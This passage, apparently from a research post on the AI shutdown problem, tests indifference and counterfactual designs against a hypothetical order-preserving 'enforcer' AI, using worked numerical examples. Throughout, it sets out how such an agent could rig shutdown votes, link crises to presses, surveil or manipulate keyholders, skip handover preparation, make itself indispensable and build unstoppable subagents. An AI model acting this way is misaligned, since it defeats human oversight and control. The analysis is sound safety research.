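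The problem can also arise without a written clause. Keyholders may feel safer in good times and see less need for an enforcer. If they vote for shutdown in half of stable orders and a tenth of crises, v_N falls from 80 to 70. The enforcer would then give up to ten years to keep them worried about threats that had passed.

Retirement on a fixed date avoids this, because the date doesn't depend on the state of the order. But the enforcer may then have to leave in the middle of a crisis, so founders would probably let the keyholders extend its term. If they extended it only in emergencies, no press would again mean a crisis. If they extended it only when they were pleased with the enforcer's work, no press would mean a stable order, and the enforcer would have no reason to prevent the crises that led to its retirement.

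### Shortages and disorder

An AI running a car factory would in theory have the same incentives, because the formula is the same for cars as for years of order. If the AI had a 75% chance of enough steel for 100,000 cars and a 25% chance of a shortage that limited it to 20,000, it would give up as many as 20,000 cars to tie its shutdown to shortages.

An enforcer can link shutdown to bad news more easily than the factory's AI can. A steel shortage may not give the factory's owners any reason to press a shutdown button, so the AI would have to give them one. For an enforcer, the bad news is a breakdown of public order, which is already when keyholders are likely to consider shutting it down, so it only has to strengthen an existing tendency.

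The enforcer also has better means of doing so. A factory AI would need to acquire weapons or influence before it could frighten a government, but an enforcer has military robots and surveillance systems from the start. The founders can't simply take these away, because the enforcer needs them for its ordinary work. An enforcer that halts during an invasion may also leave a disarmed country without protection, whereas a factory that closes during a steel shortage only loses some car production.

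An enforcer's goal could make the problem smaller in one respect. The incentive depends on how much bad news the enforcer expects, and a capable enforcer might prevent nearly all crises. If the chance of a crisis were 1%, v_N would be 99.2 years without a link, and the enforcer would give up at most 0.8 years to create the link.

Any outcome short of the best one can count as bad news, even if it isn't a crisis. The earlier enforcer had a forecast of 10,099 years, most of which came from a 1% chance that the order would last a million years. If some sign would eventually reveal which kind of order it had, the enforcer could arrange for every disappointing sign to trigger a press. Its v_N would then rise to a million years. To set up this plan, it would give up almost 99% of the order's duration in the best case, even though the plan had a 99% chance of ending in its own shutdown.

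A factory with a limited output could never gain so much. Founders could similarly limit the enforcer's gain by capping the number of years that count. On balance, an order-preserving goal seems to make this defect considerably worse, mainly because of the enforcer's powers and because an order has no fixed end.

### A rule against rigging the vote

If the shutdown rule is part of the order, the founders could write a ban on rigging the vote into the order, so that breaking the ban would end the order. As Holtman notes, compensation does not cancel incentives that come from the normal goal. That is usually a danger, but here it would help the founders, because the ban would be part of the normal goal.

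The ban would protect a sunset clause fairly well. To stay in power, the enforcer would have to rig the retirement vote while the order was stable. That breach would occur in a case without a press, where v_N counts it in full and so assigns the order no value.

It works much less well against presses in a crisis. If the enforcer rigs the vote only in crises, and always succeeds, every breach ends in a press. v_N excludes all of those cases and stays at 100, however severely the order's rules treat rigging. Even if one attempt in ten failed, the result would be 96.4 years, the same as for the failed alarms.

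The founders could close this gap by forbidding preparations to rig the vote as well as the rigging itself. The enforcer has to prepare while the order still looks stable, because it would gain nothing from rigging the vote once it had learned of the crisis and recalculated its compensation. If standing orders to manipulate a future vote counted as a breach as soon as the enforcer issued them, v_N would fall to 0, and the enforcer would not issue them.

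The enforcer would still have some lawful ways to link crises to presses. It could propose an amendment that automatically suspended it whenever a war began. The keyholders might well accept, since a war would give a powerful AI an obvious excuse to exceed its authority. Or it could report every setback immediately and in detail while saying little about its successes. If this raised the chance of a press in a crisis from 10% to 50%, v_N would rise from 80 to 87.5. The founders would find it hard to forbid prompt reports of bad news, because the keyholders need them to decide how to vote.

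Hudson uses a small simulated world to show how fixing one such behaviour can encourage another. An agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse a request, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes back to the tile to trigger more of them. The designers could forbid both the refusal and the detour in a world this simple, but Hudson argues that they could not do the same where nobody can list every such method.

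The ban therefore removes some of the enforcer's methods but not its incentive. Any permitted link that made every crisis end in a press of the shutdown button would still be worth up to 20 years to the enforcer.

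## Repairs that use counterfactuals

The enforcer has an interest in crisis triggers and sunset clauses because v_N is defined as the normal utility expected *given that no press occurs*. Learning that no press occurred can be evidence about the state of the order, but supposing that something outside the enforcer prevented a press is not. Similarly, a smoke alarm's silence is evidence that there is no fire, unless someone has taken out the battery.

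### Soares's formula

Soares and colleagues suggested in their paper that counterfactual reasoning of this kind might stop an agent from managing the news. Commenters on Nate Soares's 2014 post, who had read the paper before its formal publication in 2015, followed up the suggestion and worked out a version, which Soares, posting as So8res, restated:

- If there is no press, U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)].
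- If there is a press, U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)].

E stands for an expected value. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and means that something sets the event from outside, without changing its causes. In either case the agent receives the utility of the goal it is pursuing, plus the utility it would have expected from the other goal. *Human Control* describes a closely related rule, called causal indifference, under which the agent ranks its plans by the sum of the two "do" terms.

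The table shows how the crisis trigger and the sunset clause affect the enforcer's forecast.

| Arrangement | Forecast after learning of no press | Forecast with do(no press) |
|---|---|---|
| The vote is unrelated to the state of the order | 80 | 80 |
| Every crisis causes a press | 100 | 80 |
| Every stable order leads to retirement | 20 | 80 |

In the last column, a quarter of orders are in crisis under every arrangement, so the enforcer gains nothing by building the trigger or removing the clause.

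However, the two-line formula doesn't quite produce this result. Soares explained in a later comment that the "do" terms use the agent's forecast from before its observation. Suppose presses come in every crisis and at no other time, and a full halt scores 1. The total is then 100 + 1 without a press and 1 + 80 with one, and the average is 0.75 × 101 + 0.25 × 81 = 96. Leaving the vote alone scores 81, so the enforcer would still give up almost 15 years to build the trigger. To remove this gain, the amount added after a press has to reflect the order's actual state. The total for a press in a crisis is then 1 + 20, and the average is 81 again. Soares was restating a proposal by a commenter called lackofcheese, which had this feature because it compared the two goals for the same observations. Soares warned at the time that the new method probably had some undesirable property that nobody had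 noticed yet.

Causal indifference also gives the enforcer a reason to maintain the halt channel, because it never subtracts U_S. Keeping the channel is worth 79.99 + 1 = 80.99, and dropping it is worth 80 + 0 = 80. *Human Control* finds that causally indifferent agents prepare for shutdown and avoid building subagents that can't be stopped, if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough.

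The score a full halt needs depends on what is at stake. If rebels might seize the channel, as in the earlier example, keeping it takes 3.5 years off the forecast, so a full halt has to score more than 3.5. If the forecast is a million years, the same 5% risk of a seizure takes off about 50,000 years. A halt that scored more than 50,000 would protect the channel, but the enforcer would then give up 500 years of order to improve the quality of a halt by 1%. The commenter lackofcheese foresaw this difficulty. An AI that thought it had to take over the world to save it might decide that making its army stoppable wasn't worth the risk, while a U_S large enough to prevent this would dominate its smaller decisions. lackofcheese proposed that U_S penalise large failures more than small ones. An enforcer's founders would then need to know in advance how large the failures could be.

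### What the supposition assumes about causes

The forecasts of 80 also assume that a vote affects the order only by causing a press. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* shows what can happen when that assumption fails. It replaces the supposition with an invisible physical mechanism that has a tiny chance of holding the button up and an equal chance of pushing it down. The AI counts U_N only in worlds where the mechanism holds the button up, and U_S only in worlds where it pushes the button down. In those worlds a person's push makes no difference, so the AI has no reason to encourage or prevent one.

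But people who push the button and see nothing happen may turn to other means, such as bombs. The AI optimizes for exactly the worlds where the button fails, so it has an incentive to prevent resistance in advance, perhaps by psychological manipulation.

For an enforcer, this brings back the incentive to rig the vote. Suppose that if the keyholders voted for shutdown and the enforcer kept running, they would revolt and the order would last only 30 years. With a 0.1 chance of such a vote, the forecast with do(no press) is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75 years. The enforcer would give up almost five years of the order's expected duration to disarm the keyholders beforehand, or to persuade them not to vote for shutdown. The earlier compensation term doesn't have this problem, because v_N leaves out every case in which a vote leads to a press. The post considers telling people not to resist if the button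 fails, but calls that brittle and unrealistic.

The founders could move the supposition one step earlier and have the enforcer suppose that the keyholders voted no. There would then be no failed press for it to respond to. But the discontent behind a yes vote would remain, and if it could shorten the order's life, the enforcer would have a reason to suppress it.

The supposition also makes the enforcer plan as if the keyholders' decision had no bearing on whether a press occurs. Suppose an ally offers to extend the order by 20 years if the keyholders vote for shutdown and the signal fails to arrive, in return for a concession that shortens the order by one year now. Under do(no press), the enforcer calculates a 0.1 chance of receiving the extension and an expected gain of 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 year. In reality the signal almost never fails, so the enforcer gives up a year for almost no chance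 of gaining 20.

Stuart Armstrong raised a similar objection in the comments on Soares's post. Applied to the enforcer, his example is that the keyholders are certain to vote for shutdown, and someone offers the enforcer two years of order in exchange for one. If it gets the two years only when the keyholders don't vote for shutdown, it refuses, because it supposes only that the signal failed. If it gets them only when its internal record shows no press, it accepts, because it supposes that the record shows none. The record actually shows a press, so the enforcer loses a year. Soares agreed that this made the agent open to blackmail. The obvious remedy was to make the agent act as if nobody else could observe the record, but Soares thought this would be difficult to set up and "horribly hacky".

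### Looking for a stable action

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried to have the agent use the real probability of a press while ignoring its own power to change that probability. The agent assumes a fixed probability and finds the best action for it. The action is stable if taking it makes the real probability equal to the assumed one.

Arbital first describes a simpler version, in which the agent uses ordinary conditional probabilities, and shows that it can have no solution. In the asteroid example, the asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting, and the button starts with a 10% chance of being pressed. Treating that 10% as fixed, the AI commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, as if this would cut the chance of an impact to 10%. But the commitment makes a press 99% likely. If the AI then treats 99% as fixed, it prefers to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes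 a press 1% likely. At 1%, it prefers the first commitment again, so it keeps switching between the two.

The asteroid AI keeps switching because an impact lowers its utility whether or not a press occurs. After a press, the enforcer's utility depends only on how well it halts, and for this agent the simple version has a bad solution. If presses occur in every crisis and at no other time, their probability is 0.25. With that probability fixed, the crisis trigger is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 75.25 and leaving the vote alone is worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 1 = 60.25, so the trigger is stable.

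Olah and Taylor's actual proposal uses "do" terms instead, so the AI gains nothing by linking crises to presses. But there may still be no single stable action. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* gives an example with four actions.

| Action | Is there a press? | Score if no press | Score if press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
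| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

If the AI shuts down at once, the button is not pressed, and in the no-press column it would have done better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, the button is pressed, and it would have done better to shut down at once. The other two actions fail in the same way.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that a solution always exists if the AI may choose at random. Here it shuts down half the time and makes 10 paperclips the other half. The probability of a press is then 0.5, and each action seems to be worth 5. Both are actually worth 0, because the AI shuts down only when there is no press and makes paperclips only when there is one. An enforcer following this rule might toss a coin to decide whether to disarm when nobody had asked it to or govern so harshly that the keyholders were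 certain to vote it down.

A comment on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* points out that such an agent also ignores warnings of a press. In its example, the button is pressed if and only if a coin lands heads. The AI sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which is useful only after a press, or a staple, which is useful only without one. If paperclips are worth slightly more, the AI makes a paperclip whichever way the coin lands, because it reasons as if the press were set from outside, independently of the coin. Similarly, if every major power announced that it would vote for shutdown the next day, the announcements would give the enforcer no reason to start standing down its forces.

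### Two subagents with vetoes

John Wentworth's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes one AI containing two subagents. One maximises U_N and supposes that the shutdown button will not be pressed, while the other maximises U_S and supposes that it will. The AI acts only if both agree, and otherwise takes a default action.

Wentworth expects three results:

1. Each subagent is certain that the button will come out in its favour, so they agree that whichever turns out to be right will control the AI afterwards. The AI therefore responds to the button.
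2. Before the button is settled, neither will accept a plan that is worse for its goal than the default action. The shutdown subagent would veto a new machine that could never be stopped, for example.
3. Neither sees any way to influence the button, so the AI doesn't try to. Wentworth is least confident of this claim, because bets with outsiders might create an incentive to interfere.

For an enforcer, the veto would protect the halt channel without the founders having to decide how many years of order the channel was worth. If the default action left every machine able to halt, the shutdown subagent would reject any plan that made any machine less able to halt, no matter how much longer the plan would preserve the order.

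But the default action is hard to choose, because a worse default makes agreement easier and the veto less protective. Wentworth notes that the shutdown subagent will veto everything unless it can do better than the default. An idle enforcer is already close to shutdown, so the subagent could gain little over a default of doing nothing, even though that default seems safest. The founders could instead have the machines continue with their last orders, which might leave 40% of them unable to halt. The shutdown subagent would then have a reason to cooperate, but it would also accept any plan under which at least 60% could halt.

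An emergency would also change the subagents' bargaining positions. If an army crossed the border and the default was to do nothing, the normal subagent could lose most of its 80 years by waiting, while the shutdown subagent might lose nothing and so could demand almost any concession before it let the enforcer defend the country. Wentworth would give most of the bargaining power to the subagent that pursues U_N, but a commenter replied that either subagent could still demand a share of what it wants by threatening to veto everything else. Another commenter thought that each subagent would have a reason to destroy the other before the button's state was settled, and that the arrangement might fail if one became much cleverer than the other.

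Both subagents also plan on an assumption that may be false. One objection is that the shutdown subagent might therefore veto every long-term investment. If an investment loses 1 unit now and gains 10 in every later period, a subagent that is sure of an imminent shutdown counts only the loss. Wentworth answered that this depends on U_S, which need not count those units at all. That seems right for an enforcer, whose U_S rewards only a good halt. The shutdown subagent would care about a new border force only if the force made halting harder or easier.

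The commenters also disputed whether the AI would leave the button accessible. One first argued that both subagents would agree to rig the button in some cases, then accepted Wentworth's reply that this confused supposing with learning. But the commenter added that the subagents, having bet everything on a button they expect to move by itself, would want an undisturbed view of it and might lock it in a vault full of sensors, with no people inside. Wentworth acknowledges that the design gives the AI no reason to keep the button working or the operators alive. An enforcer of this kind could read the result of a vote accurately and still do nothing to ensure that the keyholders could hold one.

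For a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth suggests one subagent for each moment at which the first press might come, and one for no press at all. An enforcer that could be shut down on any day in a century would need about 36,500 subagents. Any one of them could veto a plan, and the enforcer would then have to fall back on the default action. If each independently had a 0.01% chance of vetoing a plan, the chance of at least one veto would be about 97%. The actual chance would be lower, because subagents for neighbouring days would usually agree.

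### The vote as a trigger

The designs so far try to make the agent ignore its influence over the button. Another approach is to choose a trigger it can't influence. In his 2010 report, Armstrong prefers something like a quantum measurement, because its probability stays constant and the AI can never work out the result in advance. If the AI learned that one result was impossible, its correction would use the average utility of a set of impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. A vote that was sure to pass would cause this error.

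A quantum event could act as a gate that lets the signal from a vote through in, say, 99.9% of cases. The correction would compare worlds with the same vote but different gate results, so the enforcer could gain nothing by tying votes to crises. But it would be indifferent only to the gate's result. If a vote for shutdown would itself harm the order, perhaps by setting off a revolt when the gate stayed closed, the enforcer would still block the vote, as it did under the baseline in which the change of goal fails.

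Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability, given everything that has happened so far, is the same whatever the agent does next. The outcome of a vote is riggable, because the agent can change its probability. If an agent's goal depends on an unriggable event, the designers can switch the goal when the event happens, without compensation, because the agent can't change the probability of the switch.

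A vote by people who live under an enforcer is highly riggable. Armstrong's 2015 paper lists ways in which an agent that learns its values by asking questions could steer the answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, word the question ambiguously, or lead them towards its preferred answer. In more extreme cases it could bribe or threaten them, or take over the channel and answer for them. An enforcer could use all of these methods on a vote. It would also control much of what people were voting about, such as how safe they felt and what they knew of foreign threats.

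### The vote under a default policy

Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual replaces an event the agent could rig with what would have happened if the agent had always followed a default policy. In their example, a concert robot hands out wristbands to increase its later reward from serving drinks. The default policy is to check everyone's ID. Under that policy, a customer would have a wristband if and only if they were old enough to drink. The counterfactual makes the robot's reward for serving drinks depend on this hypothetical wristband, which it can't affect, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The robot never has to follow the default policy, which would be a poor one because it loses a point for every ID it checks.

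An enforcer could obey the vote that would have taken place if it had followed a default policy chosen by the founders, such as guarding the borders and staying out of politics. The enforcer would gain nothing by bribing a keyholder or spreading propaganda, since neither would change the hypothetical vote. It would also have a reason to find out what people would have thought, because better information could only help it choose between its two goals.

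The method fails when the actual vote differs from the hypothetical one.

| Vote under the default policy | Actual vote | What the enforcer does if it knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Shut down | Halts |
| Shut down | Keep running | Halts against the keyholders' wishes |
| Keep running | Shut down | Keeps running against the keyholders' wishes |
| Keep running | Keep running | Keeps running |

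The problem in the third row is the most serious. Suppose the enforcer builds a network of informers, which it would not have built under the default policy, and the keyholders vote to shut it down because of the informers. Under the default policy there would have been no informers to object to, so the enforcer ignores the vote. The keyholders can never shut it down for anything it has done beyond the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the policy counterfactual is no use to people who want actual control over the agent.

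In practice the enforcer would have to estimate the hypothetical vote. Suppose the actual vote is for shutdown, and the enforcer thinks there is a 20% chance that the hypothetical vote would also have been for shutdown. Halting is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2, and continuing is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64. To halt, it would have to be more than 98.6% sure that the hypothetical vote would have been for shutdown, the same threshold as for a possibly forged signal.

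Scoring a full halt as 1,000 would lower the threshold to about 7%, but the enforcer might then halt without waiting for a vote. If it began with a 10% estimate, halting immediately would be worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10 = 109, and continuing would be worth 72. The estimate would also become harder to check over time. After fifty years under the default policy, the keyholders might have been different people, and nobody could show that the enforcer was wrong about how they would have voted.

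### A trigger the enforcer cannot tell apart

The causal counterfactual, also from Armstrong and O'Rourke, lets the agent respond to the actual event. It bases the agent's reward on special cases that the agent can't influence and can't distinguish from ordinary ones. At the concert, a person checks the ID of one customer in a hundred and corrects any mistake. The robot's reward for serving drinks counts only those customers. Giving a teenager a wristband no longer helps the robot, because the person would take the wristband away from any teenager who was checked. When the robot later sees a wristband, it serves a drink, because among checked customers a wristband means the customer is old enough.

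The founders could build a sealed device that ignores the ballots in one vote out of a hundred and announces a random result. The enforcer would see only the announcement. Its utility functions would count only when the device had chosen the result: U_S if it had announced shutdown, and U_N if it had announced the opposite. Rigging the ballots would then be pointless, because they don't affect the result in those cases. After any announcement of shutdown, genuine or random, the enforcer would halt, because U_S would apply in the only case that could still count.

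This keeps the keyholders in control, but it relies on conditions that would be hard to meet with an enforcer. The special cases must be statistically independent of the utilities they govern. If a handful of major powers had to agree on shutdown, they could compare how they had voted, notice that the device had overruled them, and revolt. The device's action would then change how long the order lasted, and the enforcer would have the same reason as before to prevent a revolt.

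The enforcer must also never learn that the device stayed off. If it learned this, neither utility would count, and it would have no preference about what it did next. The robot can't tell whether a person has checked a customer unless it is corrected, but a superhuman enforcer with surveillance systems might easily tell whether the device had replaced the count. The keyholders would also have to accept unwanted shutdowns by the device, about one every 200 years if they voted once a year.

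### Influence as a side effect

These repairs deal with rigging the vote for its own sake, where the enforcer gives up some of the order's duration to change the result. Like the original compensation term, they do much less about measures such as watching dissidents, which make the order last longer and change the vote as a side effect.

Suppose monitoring political meetings would prevent some plots and extend the order by two years, but would also frighten the opposition and halve the chance of a press, from 0.1 to 0.05. With do(no press), the enforcer values monitoring at 82 years and leaving the meetings alone at 80, so it monitors them. It would do the same if monitoring doubled the chance of a press. Indifference requires only that the enforcer ignore monitoring's effect on the vote, which it does, but monitoring still halves the keyholders' chance of shutting it down.

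The enforcer might also fail to tell people what they need to know. *Human Control* notes that causal indifference gives an agent no reason to inform people properly. If the enforcer found a serious mistake in the founders' definition of the order, it would say nothing if publishing the mistake would shorten the order by a single day.

Any capable agent could have side effects like these, but an enforcer's are likely to be much larger. An AI that runs a car factory can usually raise output without changing what its owners know or whom they meet. An enforcer makes an order last partly by influencing the people who live under it, and some of those people are the keyholders or choose the keyholders.

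The policy counterfactual prevents these side effects from changing the result the enforcer obeys, but only because it disregards the actual vote. The founders might try a compromise in which the enforcer obeys the actual vote but is penalized for influencing it. They could subtract one year for every percentage point by which its conduct raised or lowered the chance of a press relative to the default policy. Monitoring the meetings would then add two years and subtract five. But relieving a famine might also lower the chance of a press by five points, by making people more content, and the enforcer would count that against sending food. It would also have a new reason to hide its abuses, because the chance of a press would rise if the keyholders found out.

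## Planning as if shutdown will never come

An enforcer with no reason to influence a vote may also have no reason to prepare for the result. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (September 2025) illustrates this with two people walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. He carries a radio receiver, and Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If the button goes down for any reason, Bob's destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral, and a payment for the difference in travel time keeps his expected reward the same.

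In an invented example, the direct route to the bridge takes Bob 40 minutes, and another route takes 41 but passes close to the cathedral. Alice presses the button after 20 minutes. On the direct route, Bob is then 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, so he receives £10. On the other route, he is 21 minutes from the bridge and 5 from the cathedral, so he has to pay £16. Either way he ends up with what he would have earned at the bridge, which is £1 less on the longer route, so he takes the direct route even though it gets him to the cathedral 25 minutes later. The commenter points out that Bob won't give up even a second to prepare for a change of destination.

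In the commenter's view, the model "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching goals at any moment without giving the agent a reason to control the button. That seems right for Bob, because if traffic delays him, the payment is based on the new travel times, and he gains nothing by having the button pressed after bad news. An enforcer would be harder to compensate. The commenter suggests that an actuary could work out the payment afterwards, knowing everything that had happened. But the actuary would need to know how long the order would have lasted if the enforcer had kept running, and nobody could look that up as they could the traffic.

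The wider problem in the post is to design an AI that would keep its goal-switching code even if it could edit itself, and would install the same button on any robots it built. Bob has no reason to do either. He would take a taxi whose driver refused to change destination if it got him to the bridge a second sooner, just as a compensated enforcer would build disobedient subagents.

### Refusing to prepare a handover

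For an enforcer, the longer route is a handover plan. Suppose it could train human inspectors, rebuild national border forces and teach courts to settle disputes under the treaty. This would use resources and, if no one pressed the shutdown button, the order would last half a year less. If someone did press it, the order would last 70 years after the shutdown instead of 10.

| | Years if no press | Years if press | Real average, with a 0.1 chance of a press |
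|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 80 | 10 | 73 |
| Preparation | 79.5 | 70 | 78.55 |

Preparation would add more than five years to the order's real expected duration, but the compensated enforcer refuses to prepare. It plans like a U_N-maximiser that believes no press will happen (Theorem 5), and preparation would lower its forecast for that case from 80 years to 79.5. It would refuse even if the chance of a press were 0.9, when preparation would raise the real average from 17 years to about 71.

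An agent whose only purpose is to make an order last therefore leaves it fragile. Compensation removes the enforcer's reason to block the vote, but also its best reason to prepare for a shutdown. Without compensation, it would count the years the order lasted after a shutdown, so it would have a reason to prepare for a handover. It would still prefer to block the vote, because blocking is worth 79 years. But if preparation allowed the order to last 75 years after a shutdown, preparing and leaving the vote alone would be worth 79.05 years, and the enforcer would do that.

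Even the 10 years may not be safe. They depend on whatever human institutions survive under the enforcer, and keeping those institutions well practiced takes resources too. The enforcer would disband the last human inspectors if doing so would preserve the order for one more day while the enforcer was running.

The lack of preparation makes the keyholders' decision harder, because voting for shutdown would shorten the order by 70 years instead of 9.5. If they thought the enforcer's faults were as bad as losing 30 years of order, they would vote to shut down a prepared enforcer but keep an unprepared one. By not preparing, the enforcer would have made shutdown less likely without trying to.

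A formal test of human control could miss this. *Human Control* analyses a property called non-obstruction, under which people whose values changed would do at least as well with the agent's policy as they would if the agent shut down. The paper notes that an agent can pass by making itself indispensable. An enforcer would therefore pass more easily if its order would fare worse without it.

The enforcer has one reason to prepare. An accident that destroyed it would not count as a press, so v_N includes the years that would follow. If such an accident had a 2% chance and would leave the order with 10 years without preparation, preparing would raise v_N from 78.6 to 79.3, and the enforcer would prepare. With the other figures unchanged, it prepares whenever the chance of an accident is above about 0.8%. But it could instead guard against accidents by storing more copies of itself, a step in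 MacAskill's recipe. The copies would protect the order from accidents as well as preparation would, but they would be no use to keyholders who had voted to do without the enforcer.

### Bets against a press

The same fault affects any gamble whose result depends on the vote. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes an agent of the kind Soares and colleagues designed, whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Someone offers it a bet that creates one paperclip if its shutdown button isn't pressed and destroys a million if it is. The bet stays in a sealed container until long after the button matters, so it can't affect the chance of a press. The agent accepts the bet however likely a press is.

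An enforcer might accept a similar treaty. A neighbouring state offers supplies that would make the order last one day longer if the enforcer keeps running. In return, the state may annex the territory if the enforcer ever shuts down, and annexation would end the order at once. The enforcer signs because v_N rises by a day. But the order's real expected duration falls by about a year, because there is a 0.1 chance of shutdown, which would now end the order 10 years earlier.

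The treaty also gives the neighbour a strong interest in the vote. The neighbour might fund a campaign for shutdown, and the enforcer would have no reason to spend anything on opposing it. Compensation makes the enforcer indifferent to the result, but the enforcer can still give other parties a stake in it.

The keyholders could not detect this fault by checking the enforcer's forecasts. Indifference leaves its beliefs accurate, so it would correctly report a 10% chance of a press and sign the treaty anyway. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* counts bad bets as a loss of capability.

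The founders could forbid contracts that mention shutdown, but many ordinary decisions are also bets on whether the enforcer will be shut down. For example, replacing human border guards with machines that only the enforcer can operate works while the enforcer is running, but a shutdown would leave the border unguarded.

### A conflict between indifference and sensible bets

*An Impossibility Proof* shows that this trouble goes beyond one formula. It considers two conditions that designers might want an agent to meet:

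- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected normal utility.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action has the higher expected normal utility given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it, whatever the actions do to the chance of a press.

An agent that broke the second condition would give up utility in both cases for a chance of a press it wanted, which indifference should prevent. The proof describes a choice in which any agent that meets both conditions must have circular preferences.

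In the original story, an agent bets on a war between Northland and Southland by sending a courier to one of them with a letter. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He charges a small fee to carry a bet against his hosts. In a commenter's AI version, the agent chooses whether to act in a way that looks dangerous or safe instead of choosing the courier's destination, and chooses between long-term projects and work that people can safely interrupt instead of placing bets.

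An enforcer could choose between harsh and mild rule, with or without an extensive handover plan. In these invented figures, harsh rule makes an order without such a plan last slightly longer, but it also makes the keyholders much more likely to vote for shutdown. Mild rule makes a handover slightly easier.

| Policy | Years if no press | Years if press | Chance of a press | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
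| Harsh, no plan | 80 | 10 | 0.9 | 17 |
| Harsh, with a plan | 69 | 39 | 0.9 | 42 |
| Mild, with a plan | 70 | 40 | 0.1 | 67 |
| Mild, no plan | 79 | 9 | 0.1 | 72 |

The two conditions then require four preferences:

1. Harsh rule with a plan beats harsh rule without one, because the chance of a press is the same and 42 is more than 17.
2. Mild rule with a plan beats harsh rule with a plan, because the order lasts a year longer in both cases.
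3. Mild rule without a plan beats mild rule with one, because the chance of a press is the same and 72 is more than 67.
4. Harsh rule without a plan beats mild rule without one, because the order again lasts a year longer in both cases.

The fourth preference leads back to the policy that lost in the first, so the preferences form a circle. The compensated enforcer avoids this circle by ignoring the condition on bets. It considers only the years if the button is never pressed, and so chooses harsh rule without a plan, which has by far the lowest real average.

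The proof is sound, but founders can question its assumption that the agent can change the chance of a press. If every action left that chance the same, any action that met the second condition would also have the higher average, and the conflict would disappear. That might be the case if a quantum event decided the press, but not if a vote held under an enforcer did.

Weak indifference is also less harmless than it looks, because it compares averages over different sets of cases. Imagine that an order is equally likely to last 100, 60 or 20 years, and that shutdown makes no difference to how long it lasts. If only the 20-year orders lead to a press, the averages are 80 years without a press and 20 with one. If the enforcer arranges for the 60-year orders to lead to a press as well, the averages rise to 100 and 40. No order lasts any longer, yet weak indifference requires the enforcer to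 prefer this arrangement, which is a form of managing the news.

Using do(press) and do(no press) instead would remove that fault but not the conflict. The years in the table depend only on the policy and on whether a press occurs, so the figures and the circle would stay the same.

The commenter who translated the story would give up sane pure bets instead. In their example, an AI could raise human intelligence through careful studies, or release a virus that does this faster and also makes people love the AI. Neither plan is likely to lead anyone to press the button, so the condition favours the virus. An enforcer choosing between earning the keyholders' trust and drugging them might face the same comparison.

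The commenter suggests giving the press and no-press cases fixed weights, whatever their real probabilities. In a version that counts years of order in both cases, mild rule with a plan would score highest under equal weights, at 55. With a weight of 0.9 on no press, harsh rule without a plan would again score highest, so the founders would have to choose the weights well.

An agent might also have no preference between some pairs of options. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that we want an agent to turn down offers to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, while still caring about what happens if it is pressed and if it isn't, and that this behaviour implies incomplete preferences. Such an agent could avoid the circle, but only by lacking a preference that one of the two conditions requires. *An Impossibility Proof* recommends looking for agents that violate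 one or both conditions in limited and predictable ways.

### What an enforcer should do after a press

The worked examples mostly score a full halt as 1 and anything less as 0. This leaves out the problem Soares and colleagues saw in stopping an agent halfway through a job. An enforcer always has a job in progress. If its patrols stopped at the moment of the vote, an enemy could cross the border that night.

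*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes the goal as shutting down "with a minimum of further side effects". This is ambiguous for an enforcer, because an invasion a week later might count as a side effect of halting, or the measures needed to prevent it might count as side effects of a slow halt. *Human Control* gives the example of an AI in charge of an electricity network, where switching the AI off directly could be dangerous. It suggests that the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. But an enforcer may need to use a lot of influence to return control responsibly.

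The founders could write a duty to hand over into U_S, but it would need a deadline. If U_S were the number of years the order lasted after the vote, the enforcer would expect the order to last longer if it stayed, and would never finish handing over. Suppose instead that the enforcer has two years to train successors and must then halt. Its score is the number of years that independent inspectors expect the successors to keep the order going, or zero if any of its machines are still running after the deadline. It could score 40 if it had made no preparations before the vote, and 70 if it had.

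| Before the vote | v_N | v_S | f | Value of a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Preparation | 79.5 | 70 | 9.5 | 79.5 |

As with the halt channel, f cancels the 30 extra points, so the duty has no effect before the vote. (Causal indifference would favour preparation here.)

The duty does help after a press. The order then lasts 40 years instead of 10, which raises the real average from 73 to 76 years. That gain is a little over half of what early preparation would have achieved. But two years might not be enough, because an enemy might not wait, and a country that had gone decades without an army might have nobody left who could train one.

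A managed handover also leaves an armed superintelligence in power for two years after people have voted to remove it. That may be acceptable if the voters are retiring an enforcer that has done its job. If they voted for shutdown because they no longer trusted it, they would hardly want it choosing and training its successors. The enforcer could raise the inspectors' estimate by arresting everyone who opposed the new government. Soares and colleagues warn that any shutdown policy requiring an agent to dispose of dangerous materials could have unintended results of this kind, and an enforcer might decide that much of a country's industry was dangerous.

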